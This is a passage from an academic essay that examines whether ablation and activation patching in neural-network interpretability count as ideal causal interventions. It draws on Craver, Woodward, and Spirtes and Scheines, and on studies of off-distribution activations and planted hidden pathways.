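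Interference alone can't show that the tap acts through the neuron. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the same result could come from something that influences the outcome independently of the input, as oxygen does with the forest fire. Activation alone can't show it either, because a part may respond to the input without contributing to the outcome. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver excludes this increase from the mechanism on the grounds that preventing it wouldn't stop anyone performing the task. This is sensible, but Baumgartner and Casini are right that it goes beyond the official criterion, under which a single failed manipulation doesn't settle whether a part belongs to the mechanism.

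The tests also miss some genuine components, as Craver and colleagues acknowledge. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other compensates, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over from the name movers. The tests also miss a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by changing the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that it is then hard to say why gravity and road friction aren't components too.

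Toy component A is similar to the bracket. The score depends on A, but the right answer doesn't affect A's output, so mutual manipulability doesn't settle whether A is part of the mechanism.

### The dispute over parts and wholes

Michael Baumgartner and several co-authors have argued since 2016 that the top-down half of Craver's criterion requires something impossible. An ideal intervention on the worm's behaviour, with respect to the neuron, would have to affect the neuron only through that behaviour. But the behaviour consists of what the worm's parts do, so nobody can change it without also changing some of the parts directly. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* sets out the argument step by step and uses the standard term for such manipulations, "fat-handed". Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in 2021 that top-down experiments don't intervene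 on the whole. Researchers tap the worm's head, which starts the process that ends with the worm moving backwards, and the tap causes the neuron to fire in the ordinary way. On this revised view, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. In their 2025 rejoinder, Baumgartner and Casini say that tapping the head changes only the input, whereas changing the phenomenon itself would mean something like rewiring the worm's brain. They add that the new account turns constitution into a kind of causation and gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* likewise concludes that the reply removes the incoherence only by reducing constitution to causal mediation. Circuit researchers can probably accept that reduction, since "causally between the prompt and the output" is close to what they mean by a mechanism. The missing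 test for irrelevance is more of a problem for them, because they find circuits largely by discarding components.

The argument is about interventions on wholes, whereas ablation intervenes on parts. Neither side denies that researchers can set a component's activity and observe the effect on the output. Whichever side is right, researchers must still choose a replacement value. Craver's condition refers to a value φ₁ without specifying how to choose it, and the result, f(φ₁), may depend on the choice.

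The 2021 reply gives a partial answer by adding a new requirement called matching. The activities that researchers produce or inhibit in bottom-up experiments must be of the same kind as those they detect in top-down experiments, and must fall within an overlapping range. If a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses per second, both count as "activating" the neuron, but they are different activities. The amount of activity also matters. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it, but it doesn't follow that brushing a worm with a hair can kill its neurons.

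Craver and colleagues admit that the requirement is vague and that they can't yet say in general what counts as overlap. The requirement is still a reason to prefer resample ablation when the aim is to learn how a network normally works, because every donor supplies an activation that the component produces. Mean ablation of toy component B would fail the requirement, because B outputs only +1 or −1 and its mean lies between them.

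Matching values may not be enough if the background changes between experiments. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system in which the input can reach the output by two routes, one of them through a component C. In some background conditions C responds to the input, and in others the output responds to C, but never both at once. An experimenter who runs each test in a background where the tested effect appears will get every result that Craver and colleagues ask for, with matching values, although no influence passes from input to output through C. Baumgartner and Casini would catch the error by keeping the background stable, blocking the other route, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

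## Whether overwriting an activation meets the conditions for an ideal intervention

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast networks with the weather, brains and economies, and write that we can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Code that overwrites an activation performs a hard intervention as they define it, and their definition matches Pearl's replacement of an equation.

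That suggests a short argument that ablations are already ideal:

1. Overwriting an activation changes one variable and leaves the rule for computing every other variable intact.
2. Woodward's conditions require no more than this.
3. So every ablation is an ideal intervention on the activation it overwrites.

Geiger and colleagues support the first premise, but they don't go through Woodward's conditions, so the second needs a check of its own.

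### Checking the four conditions

Let X be the vector that a name mover head outputs at the last word of the sentence, and let Y be the logit difference. Let I be the researcher's choice between leaving the run alone and overwriting X with some value v.

The intervention I must cause X. Overwriting meets this condition because the code sets X to v, and the researcher can confirm this by reading the activation back. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients assigned a drug may not take it.

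The intervention variable I must also act as a switch, meaning that when the intervention is on, the activation no longer depends on its usual causes. Any full replacement meets this condition because the code discards the vector that the head computes. Adding noise doesn't meet it, because the result still depends on that vector.

Next, every path from I to Y must go through X. Overwriting the activation doesn't change the output of other heads in the same layer or of any component in earlier layers. The output of later components may change, but only because they read a stream that now contains v. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's version of the conditions explicitly requires the intervention to leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

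Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, a page from a project on testing interpretability claims, suggests that zeroing a component may fail this condition, because an unnatural value can set off non-linear effects in the normalisation steps and in the softmax (the formula that turns scores into proportions), which it counts as a confounding path. But those steps come after the component. If zeroing a head shrinks the stream, and normalisation then magnifies everything else in it, the magnification is an effect of the head's output being zero, so the path still goes through X. The gate that closes after toy component A is a similar case. The page also favours resampling because it tests many natural values instead of one. That is a good reason to resample, but it concerns invariance, which isn't one of Woodward's conditions on interventions.

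A researcher can violate the condition more easily by overwriting the head's output at every token but reporting the result as the effect of its output at the last token. The manipulation then also affects Y through the head's output at the other tokens. It is an ideal intervention on the head's output over the whole sentence, but not on its output at the last token alone.

Finally, I has to be independent of Y's other causes. Total ablations meet this condition as long as any random donor is drawn independently of the prompt. Excluding a prompt from being its own donor makes the draw slightly dependent on the prompt in small sets. For example, with ten prompts, five for each answer, five of the nine available donors have the opposite answer. Paired donors are a bigger problem, because the prompt determines the donor.

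Except with paired donors, then, the second premise holds and the conclusion follows. Any change in the logit difference is an effect of this activation being v instead of its usual value. But this conclusion is only about the activation, which is usually not what researchers want to explain.

### One vector, several pieces of information

Researchers usually study an attention head's vector to learn what information the network uses, such as the fact that "John" occurs twice. The same vector may also encode which name came first, in which case overwriting it removes both pieces of information. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that ordinary interventions replace the whole rule that determines a variable, so they can't isolate a quantity that is spread over several variables which also carry other information.

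One of their examples is small enough to calculate. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. A model stores them in two variables, y₁ and y₂, after rotating them by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94 · x₁ + 0.34 · x₂

y₂ = −0.34 · x₁ + 0.94 · x₂

A later variable undoes the rotation and checks whether both inputs were 1. When they are, y₁ is about 1.28 and y₂ about 0.60. Geiger and colleagues don't ablate anything in this example, but the effect of an ablation follows from their equations. If a researcher sets y₁ to zero, undoing the rotation gives −0.20 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂, so both stored values have changed. To change only the stored value of x₁ to 0, the researcher would have to set y₁ to 0.34 and y₂ to 0.94. Zeroing y₁ is therefore an ideal intervention on y₁ but not on the stored value of x₁, because it also affects the output through the stored value of x₂.

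Statisticians have long had a related worry. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) reports that Paul Holland accepted as causes only what an experimenter could in principle apply as a treatment, such as a drug. He excluded attributes such as obesity, because nobody can change an attribute without changing other things about the person. By analogy, an activation vector is like a drug, and the information in it is more like an attribute. Dong finds Holland's rule too strict, since scientists routinely study the effects of attributes and often have good ways of identifying those effects.

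Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that convert a network's activations into new coordinates, overwrite one coordinate and convert back. They compare this to changing one digit of a number and leaving the others unchanged. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many forms of patching fit the assumption that the basic units of a network's representations are subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activations). Overwriting a single neuron is then the special case where the subspace is that neuron's axis.

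So an ideal intervention on one piece of information is possible in principle if the researcher finds the right direction, but a wrong direction can also produce an effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which overwriting a subspace changed behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway instead of the one that carried the feature. With paired donors, the researcher doesn't need to search for a direction, because swapping the whole vector changes only what depends on the difference between the two prompts.

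### Total cholesterol and being "knocked out"

Accounts of ideal interventions assume that once we set a variable to a value, it doesn't matter how we set it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), show that it often does. Their example is total cholesterol, which has two components: HDL protects against heart disease and LDL causes it. The figures are invented:

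| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, the average risk is about 48%. Total cholesterol can be set to medium in two ways, one of which lowers the risk to 10% while the other raises it to 80%. They call such a manipulation ambiguous. Randomising patients doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a trial of one drug would yield one number, and the data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could yield a very different one. They say the most informative answer is the whole range.

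"Knocked out" seems ambiguous in much the same way, although Spirtes and Scheines don't discuss neural networks. Toy component A counts as knocked out whether its output is 0 or 5, but the score is 0 in one case and 3 in the other. When Geiger and colleagues model ablation formally, they use a variable that is 0 if the component's activation is what the prompt would produce and 1 otherwise. Zeros, means and most donor activations all count as 1. Their model avoids the ambiguity by specifying one particular ablation in advance, but a reader who learns only that someone ablated the component doesn't know which ablation was used.

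Zero can represent a fact about the input rather than an absence. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes. Four of its neurons hold the difference between the shapes in the first pair, with positive and negative differences in separate neurons. All four are zero exactly when the shapes match, so zeroing them has the same effect on the rest of the network as a matching pair. Averaging their activations over many pairs gives values that no single pair could produce, because the same difference would have to be both positive and negative. Geiger and colleagues don't draw these two conclusions, but both follow from the network's design. When they match activations to the steps of an algorithm by running inputs through both the network and the algorithm, they leave the meaning of any activation that no input produces undefined. Mean ablation would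 therefore set these neurons to definite values without making "the first pair matches" either true or false.

A defender of the argument can reply that the code writes a particular vector into the network, so the manipulation is definite and only the label "knocked out" is vague. Pearl said something similar about obesity, in a debate that Dong reviews. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman had argued that interventions on obesity are not well defined, because exercise and dieting might reduce it equally but have different effects on mortality. Pearl answered that the effect of obesity is what would happen if an intervention changed obesity alone, whatever else real programmes do.

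Dong points out two possible sources of such inconsistent results. The manipulations may have side effects, as when exercise lowers mortality by routes other than weight. It may then be possible to estimate the side effects and subtract them. Or the variable may combine things with different effects, as total cholesterol does, so that even an ideal intervention on it has no definite result. If the ambiguity is serious, researchers should usually replace the variable with finer ones.

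Zero and mean ablation have no side effects that bypass the activation. If they give different results on the same prompts, it is because the label "knocked out" covers values with different effects. Stating which value was set resolves the ambiguity.

Whether an ablation counts as an ideal intervention matters most for claims of necessity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is most naturally read as true only if Y would be y under all such interventions in the relevant circumstances. By the same standard, "the behaviour would fail without this head" requires failure under every replacement value that the speaker means to include. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that mean ablation of selected neurons reduced accuracy on the exam questions used to find those neurons, by 12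 to 14 percentage points for four models and by 28.4 for another. The paper appropriately limits its claim to necessity "under this intervention specifically", because mean ablation can produce unnatural activations.

The vague label is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for low, medium or high total cholesterol, whatever the mixture. The total is then enough to predict heart disease, but not a disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, zero and mean ablation of a head might have the same effect on the logit difference but different effects on whether the network predicts a name at all.

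### Donors that depend on the prompt

Using paired donors resembles Woodward's example of an experimenter who looks up the air pressure before setting the barometer. In Zhang and Nanda's pairs, for instance, the donor's right answer is always the other name. The original prompt determines the replacement value and also influences the output through all the other heads. The independence condition fails because, across a set of prompts, the replacement is correlated with other causes of the output.

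Toy component C shows how much this can matter. Let L be the logit of the positive answer minus that of the negative one. The earlier formula for the score is then equivalent to L = 2 · (output of C) + s, where s comes from the rest of the network and is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. Suppose a researcher uses donors with the opposite answer and looks only at the ablated runs. When the replacement is +1, s is −1 and L is 1. When the replacement is −1, s is +1 and L is −1. Changing the replacement from −1 to +1 therefore appears to raise L by 2, but the actual effect is 4. If the component had no influence on L, the same change would appear to lower L by 2.

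However, researchers who use paired donors normally compare each prompt with itself. L goes from 3 to −1 on a prompt with a positive answer, and from −3 to 1 on one with a negative answer. Both changes have the correct size, 4, and a component with no influence would produce no change. Doctors randomise patients to make the groups alike on average because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice with everything else exactly equal. For any one prompt, the donor's activation is a constant, so Geiger and colleagues define swapping in an activation from another specified input as a hard intervention.

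This reply seems right, but it only covers comparisons within a prompt. Averaging these comparisons gives the average effect of giving each prompt its own partner's activation, which may differ from the effect of an activation drawn independently of the prompt. Wang and colleagues' averages raise a milder version of this issue, because they vary with the sentence template but not among prompts that share one. Dong also notes that manipulations that fail the independence condition can still help identify an effect. Circuit researchers are well placed to use such manipulations because they chose the pairs and know exactly how the donor depends on the prompt.

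### Overwriting a whole complement

Faithfulness tests overwrite many vectors at once. To test Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, a researcher has to overwrite the other 118. This is clearly not an ideal intervention on any one of those heads, because it also affects the model's output through the other 117.

One answer is to treat the complement as a single large variable. Geiger and colleagues define hard interventions for both single variables and sets of variables, and show that the order of setting different variables does not matter. The four conditions then apply to the complement as they did to one head. Woodward's theory also allows for combined interventions. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a geneticist suspects that a second group of genes takes over when the first is inactive, and so keeps the second group inactive while varying the first. The same design could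 reveal a contribution from the name mover heads that is otherwise hidden because other heads compensate for its loss.

When several variables are intervened on at once, Woodward requires the interventions to be independent of one another. Spirtes and Scheines similarly require variables that are set together to be statistically independent afterwards, though they allow a manipulation to give variables values that never occur naturally. Setting activations to zero or to fixed means satisfies this rule, but taking them all from the same randomly drawn donor doesn't, because each activation is then evidence about the others.

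Suppose two components in the complement always have the same output, either both +1 or both −1, and a later component adds 3 to the score when they agree. With a shared donor, they still agree, so the later component still adds 3. With separate random donors, they agree only half the time, so it adds 1.5 on average. Both procedures are resample ablation and give each component a value it normally takes. A shared donor can test whether it matters that the complement as a whole matches the prompt, but not what each part contributes. Separate donors satisfy the rule about independence, but they break a relationship that always holds in the intact network.

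Treating the complement as a single variable also makes a good faithfulness score harder to interpret. The score is high when overwriting the complement has little net effect, but a small net effect can result from large effects that cancel out, as with birth control pills and thrombosis.

### What the explanation is about

The argument that ablations are ideal interventions therefore holds for zeros, fixed means and random donors. It also holds for paired donors when researchers compare each prompt with itself. But an ideal intervention on an activation can still be an inadequate test of the explanation researchers draw from it.

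Suppose researchers zero the output of a name mover head and the logit difference drops. The drop measures the effect of replacing the head's usual vector with zeros while later heads are free to respond. It doesn't establish that the network uses the name the head carries, because zeroing also removed everything else in the vector. Nor does it establish that the network needs the head, because a different replacement value might have a different effect.

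They might also conclude that the drop is the head's contribution in the intact network. This assumes that the conditions around the head stayed the same, but other heads may have taken over some of the copying. In a faithfulness test, 118 other heads would also output replacement values. Dong discusses a similar problem in ecology. Diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, and so in how stable they are. Dong suggests that diversity may still count as a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems with roughly similar interactions. A head's effect likewise depends on what the other heads are doing, so researchers who measure it have to specify whether the other heads were free to respond, fixed at their usual activations or overwritten too.

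## Activations the network never produces on its own

Zeroing a head sets its output to a known value, but the head may never produce anything like that value when the network runs undisturbed. Woodward's conditions permit this. However, later components may then respond in ways that play no part in the network's normal operation, in which case the experiment is a sound test of the network in an abnormal state. Interpretability researchers call such activations off-distribution and often give this as a reason to avoid zeros. Miller and colleagues, for instance, consider means and donor activations more principled partly because they keep a model closer to its usual activations.

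### New values and new combinations

There are two ways an intervention can create activations that no ordinary input produces. It can give a component a new value, one the component never takes on ordinary inputs, or it can create a new combination of values that each occur on ordinary inputs, but never together. Suppose two heads always output the same number as each other, either +1 or −1. Setting one head to 0 gives it a new value. Setting it to −1 while the other stays at +1 creates a new combination.

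"Never" can't be taken quite literally, because almost every fresh prompt produces vectors that differ slightly from all earlier ones. In practice, an activation is off-distribution if it lies far from the region that ordinary activations occupy. The common replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement | New value for the component? | New combination with the rest of the network? |
|---|---|---|
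| Zero | Usually | Usually |
| Mean | Often | Usually |
| Random donor | No | Usually |
| Paired donor | No | Yes, but only in what depends on the changed words |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, describes zeros as typically off-distribution unless training included layer dropout or stochastic depth. These techniques skip whole layers at random during training, so later layers are often trained with the missing output. Zero is also a normal value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs.

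Whether a mean is a new value depends on how the component's activations are distributed. Toy component B takes only two values, and its mean lies between them. If the activations form a single cluster, the mean is at its centre, but it can still be far from every activation in the cluster. This happens when the activations are vectors with hundreds of entries that vary independently, because the entries are almost never all close to their averages at once.

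A donor's activation is real, so it keeps features that averaging would destroy, such as the few unusually large entries that *The Hydra Effect* mentions. But a random donor typically moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation does, because two independent draws from the same distribution differ, in root mean square, by √2 times as much as one draw differs from the mean. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against the objection that it is off-distribution, and reports that passing a test was much harder for its circuits with values sampled from the training data than with means.

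Whether an activation counts as one the network produces on its own also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If one neuron in an MLP block gets its value from a run on another input, that value is ordinary for the neuron, but the block as a whole may now output a vector that it never outputs otherwise. Later components read only the sum in the residual stream, so a new combination of head outputs can give them a sum that the network never produces on its own. Resample ablation therefore guarantees an ordinary value only for the part the researcher overwrites.

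There is some evidence that zero ablation takes a network further from its normal state than other ablation methods do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, when single heads were ablated, zeros changed the length of the residual stream vector most. For one head in GPT-2 small's last layer, however, all the methods had similar effects on normalisation.

Makou and colleagues found a larger contrast when they ablated most of a network at once. In models with at least 410 million parameters, setting 71–95% of the edges to zero left accuracy below 0.4%. Replacing the edges with their means instead left accuracy between 14% and 68% across their models. They attribute the collapse under zero ablation to activations leaving the data manifold, the region where ordinary activations lie. That is plausible, but zeroing also removes every constant that later components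 depend on, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a control that comes closer to isolating the effect of displacement. Mean-ablating a block amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream. The control shuffles that vector's entries and adds it at the same place, which preserves its size but destroys its relation to what the block computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled vector lowered it by almost exactly as much, so nearly all of this small loss could have come from adding any vector of that size at that place. The vector's content clearly mattered in DeiT-Small, another classifier, where the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled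 vector did.

### Mixing two natural points

New combinations are hard to avoid. Satchel Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a network's ordinary activations, plotted as points with two coordinates, fill a disc of radius r. A researcher takes the first coordinate from one ordinary point and the second from another, just as resampling one of two neurons would do. Measured from the centre of the disc, let the points be:

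- donor: (r, 0)
- original: (0, r)

The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r. The mixture is therefore outside the disc, even though each of its coordinates also occurs in ordinary points.

If ordinary points are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher pairs them at random, integration shows that a share of 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%, of the mixtures fall outside it. Grant and colleagues also show that the only regions that no mixture can leave are those where every permitted value of one coordinate can occur with every permitted value of the others. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

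No replacement is safest for all networks, because the result depends on the shape the activations form. Mean ablation does better on the disc, where replacing the first coordinate with its average moves a point towards the vertical line through the centre and never takes it outside. But if the points form a thin ellipse along a diagonal, so that the two coordinates rise and fall together, replacing one coordinate with its average takes any point near a tip outside.

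Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods take real language models from their ordinary activations:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rebuild an activation from a small number of features. The researchers put the rebuilt version in place of the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a new set of coordinates for the activations, then swaps in some of the coordinates from another input.

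Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points in one cloud have to travel to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between altered and ordinary activations than in a baseline comparing ordinary activations with each other. They did not test zero ablation or whole-head resampling, so their measurements can't be used to rank the ablations in the table above. They also stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method invalid.

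### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether divergence matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless when later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output doesn't change, no matter how unusual h + v is. For example, a layer that computes only h₁ + h₂ can't register the addition of (1, −1). Mathematicians call the set of all such vectors the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ by requiring that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every ordinary activation x under consideration.

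Toy component A gives an example outside matrix algebra, since its mean is a new value but leaves the gate open.

Whether a displacement is harmless depends on the claim being made. A displacement might change an intermediate layer, but its effect might cancel out before the output. It would then be harmless for a claim about which answer the network gives, but not for a claim about that layer.

Real networks also seem to suppress many small disturbances that are not exactly in a null space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream vector in an early layer without changing its length, then measured the effect near the end of the network. In six models, small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to rotations towards directions associated with a single concept, such as gender or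 wealth, than to rotations towards a mixture of two such directions. This makes it plausible that much small divergence is harmless when it does not point towards a particular concept. It is weaker evidence that ablation is harmless, because ablation can make large changes, often along directions that later components use.

Divergence is pernicious, in Grant and colleagues' terms, when it activates a hidden pathway. This is a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. They construct a small network with four inputs and three units to show how this can happen:

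unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural input vectors. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B vectors to turn them into class A.

| Input vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
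|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B vector, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B vector, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the classification to A. The first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The second works through unit 1, which natural class A inputs also activate. Someone who looked only at the scores would take both as confirmation that the network represents class A with the patched direction.

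Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched vector to the nearest blend of natural class A vectors. The first patch then stops working, which they take as confirmation that it worked only because of divergence. But the nearest blend is the average of the two class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network gives it a score of 0 too. The same correction would undo the second patch, which never used the hidden unit, so the check can't distinguish the two patches. The example also counts against assuming that means are neutral, since the network doesn't classify the average of these two class A vectors as class A.

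### Planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions work through hidden pathways, so a detector can't be tested against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

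Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input to a later MLP block. Liu and Chen recorded the highest value along that direction on any benchmark prompt and set the unit's threshold slightly above it, so the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt and the model's decisions stay the same. An intervention that raises the input above the threshold along that direction activates the unit, which then pushes the model towards one of the answers.

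There were four kinds of pathway. The first consisted of new units, the second drove one existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third drove 64 neurons outside theirs. The fourth spread its influence over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of activations was abnormal.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The interventions included replacing the whole residual stream vector at one token with the vector from a paired prompt, mean-difference patching and several versions of DAS, but not zero or mean ablation. They counted an intervention as successful if the model gave the answer appropriate to the other prompt. If switching off the planted pathways reversed that answer, they counted the intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism.

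Liu and Chen first tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far the altered activation was from natural ones. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Two standard distance measures, one based on the nearest natural activation and the other on the local shape of the natural region, scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the gender task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

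This counts against the idea that a replacement is trustworthy as long as it looks realistic. It doesn't quite contradict Grant and colleagues, who found in small synthetic networks that DAS alignments with less divergence also worked better on new classes. They compared whole alignments, and a measure can predict which alignments generalise without identifying which individual interventions went wrong.

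For their own test, Liu and Chen instead rerun the intervention while clamping downstream MLP neurons to the range they have in natural runs with the same answer (excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end). If much of the logit difference disappears, the decision depended on abnormal activity. For the three kinds of pathway that push neurons outside their range, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen rightly treat these cases as a sanity check, because the clamp almost reverses the procedure they used to make the pathways.

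The fourth kind is more informative, and the test was weak on it, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving later activity towards nearby natural activity raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.48 on the gender task. New combinations are therefore much harder to detect than new values. This matters for resample ablation because it replaces ordinary values with other ordinary values, although the new combination can still push some later neuron out of its range.

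Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task came mostly from the planted units. In GPT-2 small, penalising abnormal downstream activity during training cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Zeros, means and randomly drawn donors don't involve a search, so they could activate a hidden pathway only by accident. Optimal ablation should be checked more carefully because it searches for its constant.

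Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, with nothing planted. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if abnormal activity supplied more than the typical logit difference of a natural run. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions were suspicious in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Whole-vector swaps from a paired prompt, their closest method to resample ablation, produced no suspicious successes in any model.

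The exception was a version of DAS that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on the agreement task were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B (49 of 154 in one setting), compared with none of 2,232 in Pythia-6.9B. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism, and clamping can overstate dependence if later layers respond to the clamp itself.

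The low rates are encouraging only about abnormal activity in individual neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons' activations left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when the activations stayed within it.

### Should an intervention preserve normal correlations?

An intervention is supposed to break correlations, so keeping every activation and every combination of activations as natural as possible can defeat its purpose. Someone who moves a barometer needle by hand creates combinations of reading and air pressure that never occur otherwise, which is why the experiment is informative.

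Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the argument for feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. Their example is a function with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Suppose a function of two inputs returns x₁, and the inputs are always equal in the data, each being 0 or 1 half of the time. One way to assign credit to x₂ when both are 1 uses only inputs that occur in the data. Before either input is known, the expected output is 1/2. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises it to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ adds nothing. The Shapley value, a standard method, averages x₂'s contribution over the two orders and gives it a credit of 1/4, although the function ignores x₂.

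The other approach sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ independently. Some draws give the pair (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. The expected output stays at 1/2, so x₂ correctly gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this is the right way to drop a feature, because the goal is to measure how the inputs affect the algorithm's output, regardless of why the inputs are correlated.

The same reasoning applies to two heads whose outputs always match. If researchers permitted only natural combinations, they would have to change both heads together and could never find out which one a later component uses. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, give a more general version. Suppose component B's output b depends on component A's output a through b = ma + c. Overwriting A alone lets B respond, so the pair stays on that line. Overwriting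 B alone leaves A at its original value a₀. Now add this term to any hypothesis about how the output depends on the two components:

λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The term is zero in both experiments, so neither can detect it, however large λ is. Detecting it requires overwriting A and B together, in a combination that neither experiment produces. Kadu and colleagues calculate that, for components connected in this linear way and hypotheses with terms up to cubic, single-component experiments miss 30% of the hypotheses' independent dimensions when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five.

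The opposing view also comes from feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected to evaluating models at points that never occur in the data, because this can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between keeping and breaking these correlations a catch-22. Keeping them can credit a feature that has no effect, but breaking them means running the model on inputs where it may not behave as it normally does.

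Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows what can go wrong. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network decides by the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Take an original input with activations (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and a donor with (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Replacing only h₂ with the donor's value gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The decision switches to the donor's, exactly as it would if h₂ carried the relevant information. But h₂ never makes the difference on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though approximate cancellation seems less far-fetched.

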